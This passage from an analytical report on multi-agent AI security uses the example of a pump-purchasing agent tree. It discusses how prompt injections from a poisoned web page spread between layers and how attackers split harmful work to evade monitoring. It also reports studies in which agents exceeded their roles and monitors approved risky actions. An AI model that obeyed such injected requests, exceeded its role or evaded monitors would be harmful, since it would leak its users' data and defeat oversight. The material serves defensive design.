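A person with access to every layer also has to decide where to look. If the manager reads two readers' transcripts at random, the chance of picking the ninth reader's is 22 percent. With 125 readers and ten transcripts, the chance of finding one particular reader's is 8 percent. Tracing claims to their sources scales much better, because if each claim in the recommendation links to its source, the manager can check the decisive one in a single step, however deep the tree is. A false claim that openly changes the recommendation has to appear in its reasoning, so the reasoning is a good place to look.

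This method works less well for harm spread over many agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which Anthropic's monitoring failed because attackers had divided harmful work among agents. The foundation argues that a group of agents may be hard to monitor even when each agent is easy to monitor. An overseer therefore needs a record that combines the agents' actions, as well as access to each agent.

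### Choosing and arranging the models

Having sibling agents judge before they see one another's conclusions guards against cascades, but it requires several agents to examine the same maker. The purchasing company could limit this to the two or three makers on the shortlist. The second reader should start from a different source, in case the first reader's page is poisoned. If the readers disagree, their lead should report that they disagree. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests hand-offs in which repeated agreement makes a dissenting view look like part of a consensus.

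Using different models at adjacent layers prevents only some shared mistakes, and the models can vary widely in how well they review. Among Hu's monitors, with the "unverified" label visible, Llama-3.1-8B approved 5 percent of risky actions and Mistral-7B approved all of them. A company that chose its second model only because it was different could end up with a much weaker reviewer.

The model that reads untrusted text probably deserves the most care, because whether injections spread in *Kill-Chain Canaries* depended largely on that model's summary. But no model is fully resistant. Muruaga cites a competition in which attackers succeeded against all 13 frontier models, at rates between 0.5 and 8.5 percent per attempt. Even at 0.5 percent, an attacker who made a hundred independent attempts would have a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

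Subagents are commonly given cheaper models, but the readers are the layer that most needs a strong one. They are also the most expensive layer to upgrade, because a three-layer tree with a fan-out of five has 125 readers among its 155 subagents. The short warning that stopped self-copying messages costs almost nothing by comparison.

### Four defenses together

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Paul and Nandy (2026) combined several of these measures. Their system had six agents: an orchestrator and one each for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Paul and Nandy tried 14 kinds of attack on it, through user input, tool results, messages between agents, and manipulation of the orchestrator. Two thirds of the agents could be made to exceed their roles in at least one way, despite instructions to stay within them.

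| Defense | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Signed messages that record their origin | Injection between agents down 91% |
| Cleaning text whenever it enters or leaves an agent | Injection through tool results down 78% |
| Tools limited to each agent's role | No agent gained extra privileges |
| Watching for unusual message patterns | 84% of cascading attacks caught |

The overall success rate fell from 31.2 to 4.2 percent. Injection through tool results, which the poisoned page would use, had succeeded in 43 percent of attempts. A 78 percent reduction would still leave that route's success rate above 9 percent, so the overall rate is probably too optimistic for a system that reads the web.

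Signing seems far more useful here than in the four-agent pipeline, but the attacks were different. A signature exposes a message forged by an outsider, but if the ninth reader accepts the false figure from the poisoned page and repeats it in its own report, the signature on that report is still valid.

The 4.2 percent also comes from a fixed list of attacks. Paul and Nandy report that attackers who adapt to a single defense get past it more than 85 percent of the time. That is a good reason to combine defenses, but it doesn't show how often an attacker who had studied all four would get past the combination.

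### Narrow channels between layers

Free text lets a reader pass on almost anything, including an attack. In *Universality and security amplification*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes splitting hard questions into pieces too simple to contain an attack. If the simplest attack that works on a single agent has complexity k, and a group can break every question into pieces less complex than k, then no member sees an attack that would work on it, and an attack on the group must be more complex. Christiano hopes that repeating the process, with groups in place of single agents, would make attacks harder to find each time, which adding copies of the same reviewer would not do.

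A low-bandwidth overseer accepts only a small, fixed set of possible messages, while a high-bandwidth overseer reads free text. Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ simple questions (about 27 bits) contain no attack on a careful person, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). A twenty-character email address needs roughly 100 bits, so an attacker could not fit one into a 27-bit message.

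Suppose each reader fills in a form with the maker (nine options), a three-digit failure rate and the kind of source (four options). The form can be filled in 36,000 ways, which is about 15 bits. A company could test the orchestrator on all of them, which it could never do with free-text reports. A link to the original page would be too long for such a form, so the software would have to attach it where the orchestrator doesn't read it.

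This security leaves the overseer with less evidence. Christiano gives the example of a translator who translates worse because they never see a whole sentence. A reader that notices hidden text can't report it on the pump form unless the form includes a box for it. The form also doesn't keep out a false figure of 0.2 percent. Christiano acknowledges that well-behaved agents may still behave badly as a group, and it is uncertain how many difficult tasks can be split this finely.

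*MarkovSim* (2026), an agent system for engineering simulations, uses a milder version. Its agents pass on only fixed-layout documents that refer to data files by location, not their internal conversations. An engineer approves the problem specification and the plan before the next agent starts. The documents still contain free text, so restricting handoffs this way reduces clutter more than it keeps out attacks.

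### One lead and 999 helpers

In one of the largest documented agent teams, one agent led and 999 helped, so the delegation depth was one. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how the team reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Anthropic gave its agents 60 statements to prove, a sketch of the proof and 47 results from its earlier proof, but did not tell them how to organize themselves.

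Agents shared information mainly through a database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. Any agent could read another's notes without relying on a chain of summaries. For the proof, they used a shared code repository, where an automatic grader checked their submissions.

The safety controls did not rely on the lead. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access and could reach the database, the repository and the Claude model only through a gateway. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. Martin and colleagues say that no single layer of defense can contain a team of agents.

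A lead agent could not have examined the work of 999 helpers closely, but it didn't need to, because the proof language Lean rejects an invalid step regardless of which agent wrote it or how confidently. Lean cannot check whether a valid proof is of the intended theorem, so another program compared the earlier proof's theorem statement with the one in a standard library, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains.

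The experiment shows that a very flat team can work when software checks the result, but pump recommendations have no equivalent of Lean. It also provides little evidence about resisting injections, because the proof team read no untrusted web pages. In a system that reads the web, the same kind of database could spread a poisoned note to every agent in one hop. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, suggest that dividing up shared memory and privileges may protect such systems more durably than filtering prompts alone.

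### A deep tree and a shallow one

The purchasing company can compare its thirteen-agent system with a flatter one in which nine readers report directly to the orchestrator. The comparison again assumes that the relay rate is 0.3 for free text and that the orchestrator obeys half of the injected requests it receives. It also assumes that the ninth reader sometimes notices the hidden text and writes a warning, which survives each hop at the same rate.

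| | Nine readers, no team leads | Three team leads |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden request reaches the orchestrator | 30% | 9% |
| Budget leaves, with no policy check | 15% | 4.5% |
| Budget leaves, if policy allows email only to the manager | 0% | 0% |
| Warning reaches the orchestrator as free text | 30% | 9% |
| Warning reaches the orchestrator in a field that software copies | 100% | 100% |

The zeros depend on the policy being correct and every email passing through it. Without these structures, the team leads block more attacks but also lose more warnings. The structures make both results independent of depth, because no agent in the middle decides whether the email goes out or the warning gets through.

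The shallow tree is therefore the better choice for nine pump makers. Each reader would run a resistant model, have no access to email, and return a form with fields for price, currency, failure rate, source and suspicious content. Software would attach the saved page. The form would make the Canadian price hard to misread, provided the reader entered the currency correctly, and would list the 0.2 percent figure as the maker's own claim. A second reader could look for the laboratory test if that maker reached the shortlist, and the manager could open the source of the figure that decided the choice. The main drawbacks are a more expensive model for the readers, some duplicated work, and the time needed to write the form and the email policy.

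The case for team leads is stronger with 125 makers, because free-text reports could take up too much of the orchestrator's context. Software could sort 125 forms without leads, but some questions need an agent to compare long documents and explain the differences. A lead doing that work should use the saved pages as well as the readers' reports, and should have no more authority than its readers. Each added lead also gives an attacker another central point to target.
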